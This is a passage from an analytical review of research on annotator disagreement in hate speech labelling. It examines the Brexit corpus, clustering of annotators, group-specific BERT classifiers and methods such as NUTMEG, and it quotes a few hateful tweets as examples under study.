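The Brexit result is the most convincing, because the researchers knew who the annotators were. Clustering by labels alone exactly separated the three people of Muslim immigrant background from the three in the Control group, which is one of 31 possible ways to divide six people into two groups. Clustering by words put one Control member in the other cluster, so the method dropped that person. The words that distinguished the Muslim-background annotators concerned Muslims, invasion and terrorism. Any distinctive words in the other cluster looked like noise.

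On Sexism and Racism, the clustering contradicts the 2020 split. The P-index search had divided the four columns into pairs, while the new method separated the activists' column from the three crowd columns. The new division makes more sense because it follows a known difference in expertise. For instance, the crowd flagged tweets that quoted someone else's sexist insult, and the activists did not. The 2020 group models for these datasets therefore probably mixed activist and crowd opinion.

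Some of the other interpretations are weak. In the Italian migrant data, agreement within cluster A was 0.03, close to chance, and the researchers regard its members as outliers, so the method may have separated careful annotators from careless ones. Cluster B, which they call very sensitive to xenophobia, labelled fewer tweets hateful than cluster A did. On Racism, the evidence for sensitivity about Asians includes pornographic spam with the hashtag "asian".

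Clustering can produce more than two groups, but the researchers chose two for every dataset after looking at plots. Like the P-index search, the k-means algorithm they used divides annotators into groups even if no real groups exist, because it always returns the requested number of clusters. The researchers did not train classifiers on these clusters.

Lo and Basile (2023), in *Hierarchical Clustering of Label-based Annotator Representations for Mining Perspectives*, took that next step with irony. They clustered 74 annotators in two ways, trained a BERT model on each cluster's labels, and combined the models' predictions by majority vote. This is a fairer test than the "either model" rule because it has no built-in bias towards flagging. F1 for ironic texts rose from 0.370 to 0.443 with one clustering method and 0.404 with the other, while accuracy fell slightly. The gain may come from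 the voting itself, since several models combined often beat a single model, and Lo and Basile did not compare their clusters with random ones. The clusters barely matched the annotators' gender, generation or nationality, apart from some link with nationality under one method. So people who label alike need not have similar backgrounds, although the Turin group had started from the idea that they would.

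### Separating group opinion from noise

Other researchers model each annotator individually instead of grouping them. Yin, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *AnnoBERT*, combined a representation of each annotator with the text and the wording of the labels. Their model still predicts the merged label, and it improved most on datasets where hate speech was rare. Many crowd workers label only a few texts, which leaves models that predict each person's labels with too little to learn from, as Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) warn in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, a paper Basile co-wrote. They also measure whether their own model serves marginalized annotators as well as others.

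Keeping every label preserves mistakes along with opinions. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to remove the mistakes while keeping disagreement between groups. Their statistical model assumes that each text has a correct label for each group, and that these labels may differ between groups. It also assumes that each annotator gives their own group's label with a certain probability, called their competence, and otherwise chooses by personal habit. The model estimates the groups' labels and the annotators' competence together from the observed labels. Annotators who often disagree with the majority keep a high competence score if they agree with their own group, while those who disagree with both get a low score and their labels count for less.

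In a simulation with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, majority voting and four other methods got the minority's labels wrong more often as the groups diverged. NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's labels. Its competence estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older model that assumes one correct label for everyone. The simulated annotators behaved as NUTMEG assumes, with no differences of opinion within a group, so these figures are probably a best case.

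Ivey and colleagues then trained classifiers on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with groups based on gender, age, race and education. They compared the predictions with how each group in a new set of annotators had labelled the texts, which is the kind of test Akhtar wanted. Training on NUTMEG's labels improved predictions for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness, the task closer to hate speech. Many of the disagreements about offensiveness seemed to be individual. For example, some annotators found an encouraging remark offensive because it contained a vulgar word.

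NUTMEG also requires each annotator's group as input. Ivey and colleagues suggest that clusters could stand in for known groups, but they haven't tested this. NUTMEG is also less accurate for small groups. With five labels per text, it was 92% accurate on the opinions of a minority that made up 30% of the annotators. For a minority of 10%, it would have needed more than 15 labels per text to reach the same accuracy. Ivey and colleagues therefore advise researchers to make sure that enough people from each small group label the data, rather than simply collecting more labels overall.

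## Whose opinions matter: labels from the people targeted

In 2021 Akhtar and colleagues chose their own annotators to compare labels from people the tweets attack with labels from people the tweets don't attack.

### The Brexit corpus

The researchers started with about 5 million tweets with the hashtag #Brexit, posted between 22 and 30 June 2016, around the referendum on leaving the European Union. They selected tweets with keywords about immigration, Islam and xenophobia, including several slurs, and removed duplicates. They then drew 1,120 at random from the roughly 17,000 that remained. They also considered the keywords "racist" and "racism", but dropped them because most tweets containing them accused British people of racism.

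Six volunteers labelled every tweet. The Target group again consisted of three people of Muslim background, who were all students and first- or second-generation immigrants from developing countries. The Control group consisted of three Western researchers with annotation experience. Both groups were mixed in gender.

The volunteers marked each tweet yes or no for hate speech, aggressiveness, offensiveness and stereotype. Under the guidelines in Akhtar's thesis, a tweet is hate speech only if it concerns migrants or Muslims and the writer intends to spread, incite or justify hatred or violence against them. Aggressiveness covers physical harm and hostile policies, and offensiveness covers emotional harm. A stereotype is a widespread false belief about the group, such as that immigrants are invaders or criminals.

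| Category | Positive tweets | Kappa, all six | Kappa, Control | Kappa, Target | Mean P-index, real split | Mean P-index, best other split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 106 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Aggressiveness | 87 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Offensiveness | 206 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Stereotype | 151 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

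Every pair of annotators from the same group agreed more on hate speech (kappas from 0.41 to 0.66) than any pair from different groups (0.20 to 0.28), as in the 119-tweet pilot. Of the ten ways to split the six annotators into two groups of three, the real split had the highest mean P-index for hate speech, aggressiveness and offensiveness. Another split scored slightly higher for stereotypes, probably because one Control annotator agreed more with all three Target annotators than with either of the other two Control annotators.

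As in the pilot, ten splits are too few to rule out chance, since no test based on them can give a p-value below 0.1. Coming first in three categories adds little evidence, because the same six people supplied all the labels.

### The 62 opposed tweets

On 62 tweets, everyone in the Target group saw hate speech and everyone in the other group saw none. The reverse never happened. All six annotators agreed that a tweet was hateful only 13 times.

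One of the 62 is a sarcastic tweet about Christian Eastern Europeans showing solidarity with Muslims, whom the writer calls rapists and parasites on the welfare system. In another, the writer asks someone to put up a loving picture of a refugee and describes the refugee as a savage, a rapist and a murderer.

Akhtar asked a Target annotator about the first tweet. The annotator said that the words were stereotypes but still quite hateful, and that people like him regularly faced such hate. Akhtar believes that the Control group found the tweet offensive but not hateful. The offensiveness labels give this some support, since the groups were also unanimous and opposed about offensiveness on only 13 of the 62 tweets. On the other 49, at least one Control annotator found the tweet offensive or at least one Target annotator did not.

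A count of 62 to 0 is too lopsided to be random error, so these six people applied different thresholds. But the opposite result was very unlikely with this corpus, because the keywords picked out tweets about immigrants and Muslims and the guidelines excluded hate against anyone else. The closest case to a reverse is a tweet calling for the deportation of Anna Soubry, a British politician who opposed Brexit, which two Control annotators and no Target annotators labelled hateful. Soubry is neither a migrant nor a Muslim, so the guidelines seem to rule out that label.

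The count also can't explain why the thresholds differed. As in the pilot, the cause could be annotation experience rather than background. The researchers briefed and trained everyone, but experienced annotators may still have been stricter about looking for evidence of the writer's intention. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) notes that less experienced annotators in Waseem's 2016 study were more likely to label items as hate speech. The Brexit labels differ in the same direction. On average, the Target annotators called 20.5% of tweets hateful, and the Control annotators about 5%. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed experienced annotators of Muslim background or inexperienced Western ones.

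### Models trained on each group's labels

The researchers trained BERT models on 85% of the tweets and tested them on the other 168. They compared the same four kinds of classifier as in 2020.

The F1 scores below are averages over the positive and negative classes, so they look better than the earlier scores for hateful tweets alone. The brackets show how many positive tweets each classifier found, followed by its number of false alarms. Akhtar and colleagues don't give these counts, but the counts here are consistent with the scores they published.

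| Category (positive test tweets) | Baseline | Control | Target | Inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (18) | 0.684 (11, 19) | 0.514 (1, 3) | 0.736 (17, 25) | 0.730 (17, 26) |
| Aggressiveness (19) | 0.686 (5, 0) | 0.679 (6, 4) | 0.733 (8, 4) | 0.729 (9, 7) |
| Offensiveness (26) | 0.720 (9, 1) | 0.773 (14, 6) | 0.821 (17, 6) | 0.793 (18, 11) |
| Stereotype (20) | 0.541 (2, 4) | 0.514 (1, 1) | 0.640 (12, 27) | 0.649 (13, 28) |

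The Target model beat the baseline in every category. On hate speech, it correctly flagged six more tweets than the baseline and wrongly flagged six more. That is a small difference to base a conclusion on, especially since the counts appear to come from a single run, whereas the 2020 scores were averages over five.

The researchers' description of the results doesn't always match their tables. On stereotypes, the Control model had an F1 of 0.514, against 0.640 for the Target model, yet they write that the Control model did better, and suggest that experts in annotation recognise implicit content more easily. The Control model scored higher only in precision and accuracy, and it flagged just two tweets. A program that flagged nothing would have had the same accuracy, 88.1%. The Control model also had a lower F1 than the baseline on both hate speech and stereotypes, although the researchers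 write that the group models always outperformed the baseline on these.

The Control annotators used the hate speech label so rarely that their model had at most about 50 hateful examples to learn from, while the Target model had several times as many. The Control model's failure on hate speech therefore doesn't show that its annotators had poor judgement.

### How ties affect the test

The rule for breaking ties in the gold standard could decide which model scores higher. The six annotators split three to three on all 62 opposed tweets. A random test set of this size would contain about nine of these, which is a lot when only 18 test tweets count as hateful. If the nine are labelled hateful, a Target model that has learned its annotators' view gets them right, and a Control model that has learned its own annotators' view gets them wrong. If they are labelled harmless, the reverse happens.

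Neither the paper nor Akhtar's thesis states the rule for breaking ties. According to *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, some teams break ties in favour of the positive class, and others bring in additional annotators.

The published figures suggest that the Turin group didn't treat all ties alike. Of the individual labels, 12.9% were "hateful", kappa was 0.35, and 13 tweets got six hateful votes, which limits how the remaining votes could be distributed across tweets. The gold standard would contain more than the reported 106 hateful tweets if every tie had counted as hateful, and almost certainly fewer if none had. The researchers may have decided ties at random or case by case.

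Another option is to leave ties unbroken. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition on learning from disagreement, reused the hate speech labels under the name HS-Brexit. Teams had to predict soft labels, meaning the share of annotators who chose each answer, so a tie became 0.5. They also knew which group each annotator belonged to. A University at Buffalo team built a representation of each annotator but came tenth on this dataset. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), on the next edition of the competition, says the usefulness of modelling individual annotators or groups still needs more thought.

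Mastromattei, Basile and Zanzotto (2022), in *Change My Mind*, used the corpus to train group models that take a sentence's grammatical structure into account, then mapped which words and phrases contributed most to each decision. The words that made a sentence offensive differed between the two groups' models. This finding is more informative than a difference in F1, but it comes from the same six annotators, so it can't separate background from experience either.

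### The case for the targeted group

Akhtar and colleagues offer two answers to the question in their title. A platform could use the model trained on hate speech victims' labels, to "give voice" to the targeted group, or the Inclusive classifier, which they say gives voice to all perspectives equally.

Fleisig and colleagues give a moral and a factual reason for preferring the targeted group's judgement, and they state both more explicitly than the Turin group does. The moral reason is that members of the group would suffer the harm, so their judgement should count for more. The factual reason is that they know most about such harms from experience. To support the factual reason, Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of gang-related tweets in which people familiar with the community's language made better-informed judgements than other annotators. If both reasons are right, a majority vote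 among outsiders is a poor way to decide whether a text is harmful.

These premises give a stronger reason to defer to the Target group on offensiveness than on hate speech, so one could defer to it only on offensiveness. A Muslim immigrant is well placed to know whether a tweet hurts Muslim immigrants, which is roughly what the offensiveness label records. But the guidelines define hate speech by the writer's intention, and being the target of a tweet gives no special insight into that, except where experience helps someone recognise coded language.

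It's also doubtful that three students can speak for Muslim immigrants in Europe. Their kappa of 0.58 implies that they split two to one on about 230 of the 1,120 tweets, nearly four times the number on which each group was unanimous but the two groups disagreed. When the researchers take a majority vote within the Target group, they discard the opinions of outvoted members of the targeted community, which is the problem they set out to solve. Recruiting more people and keeping their labels separate would show developers how divided the community is.

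Someone also has to choose the groups. Akhtar, Basile and Patti compared Muslim immigrants with Western researchers, but they could have divided the annotators by gender, native language or politics. One of the polarized tweets calls Islam and white progressives the two biggest evils in the world, and it isn't obvious whether Muslims, progressives or both should judge it. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has difficulty with statements that set groups against each other.

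### Predicting what the targeted group would say

That approach chooses the group separately for each text. One language model predicts whom the text targets. Another predicts how offensive a particular annotator would find it, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very), using the text and a short description of the annotator's demographics and answers to a survey about online content. Combining the two gives an estimate of how members of the targeted group would rate the text. Developers could then give more weight to women's opinions on a text about women and to Muslims' opinions on a text about Muslims, without training a separate model for each group.

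Fleisig and colleagues tested this on American data with five ratings per text. Their model predicted the mean rating of annotators from the group a text targeted with an average error of 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators. Its weak point is identifying the target. On 100 texts that the researchers checked by hand, it named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least partly the right ones 81% of the time.

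Annotators' survey answers were about as informative as their demographics. Across all annotators, adding either one to the text reduced the error for individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69. The most useful single item was whether the annotator considered toxic posts a problem, narrowly ahead of race.

*Beyond Demographics* (2025) raises a related doubt about studies that report gains from demographics, because some never check whether knowing which individual is answering would work as well. Fleisig and colleagues did check, and annotator IDs made their predictions slightly worse. They suspect their language model couldn't make good use of IDs, since an earlier system that combined IDs with demographics had a much lower error on the same data.

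Fleisig and colleagues don't want predictions to replace people. They warn against tokenism and against attributing a single opinion to a whole group. Their model also predicts how much members of the targeted group will disagree with one another, which partly answers the objection that opinions differ within any community. They suggest sending divisive texts to human moderators.

### The case for including every group

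The Turin group's other answer uses the reasoning behind the Inclusive rule, that each group notices hate speech the other misses. It makes sense to flag whatever any group finds hateful if no group's perception takes priority and missing hate speech is worse than a false alarm.

The drawback is that a platform will flag more lawful speech. Under the guidelines, hate speech includes presenting immigrants as a threat to people's welfare or as competitors for government resources, which people often do in ordinary arguments about immigration policy. In the hate speech test, Inclusive flagged 43 of 168 tweets, 26 of them wrongly by the majority's standard. Each additional group can add flags but not remove any, so the more groups a platform includes, the more the result depends on the most sensitive one.

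Akhtar and colleagues see the ability to trace each flag to a group as an advantage. This helps a moderator who reviews the flag, but it does little for someone whose post a platform deletes automatically.

The Brexit experiment can't show which answer is better, because both led to almost the same hate speech classifier. The Control model flagged the same 42 tweets as the Target model and one more, which was a false positive.

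### Does identity predict labels?

The factual premise implies that people judge hate against their own group differently from outsiders. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a much larger scale, with about 136,000 labels from more than 8,000 annotators. For each of 29 characteristics, such as being a woman or being Mormon, it compared how people with and without the characteristic labelled posts about people who have it. The labels differed significantly for 16 characteristics. Members of the targeted group saw more hate than outsiders for ten of these and less for six.

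Giorgi and colleagues found mostly mild differences between annotators from the targeted group and other annotators. When the two groups disagreed, one usually gave the more severe label at most five times for every three times the other did. Among the exceptions were transgender annotators, who differed strongly and often from others on posts about transgender people. But broad categories can hide opposite tendencies. Across all targets, transgender women tended to see more hate than other annotators, while transgender men tended to see less.

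Other recent results are mixed. The apunim study, *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), linked polarization to ethnicity in all but one dataset. But in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), women were not significantly more likely than men to label tweets sexist, and differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, Republicans applied the hate speech label more often than other political groups, but the association with ideology was weak (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1).

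Annotators can disagree sharply on a few texts even when the average effect is weak. The 62 opposed tweets make up only 5.5% of the Brexit corpus, so recruiting annotators by identity may make a large difference for only a small share of posts. The moral premise doesn't depend on these averages, since one can hold that the people attacked deserve a say even if they usually agree with everyone else.

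When Giorgi and colleagues gave a language model each annotator's characteristics and asked it to label the same posts, the strength and direction of its biases were essentially uncorrelated with those of the real annotators. Developers may be tempted to use language models this way because finding annotators from each targeted group is slow. The study used small open models, the largest with under 11 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for current models.
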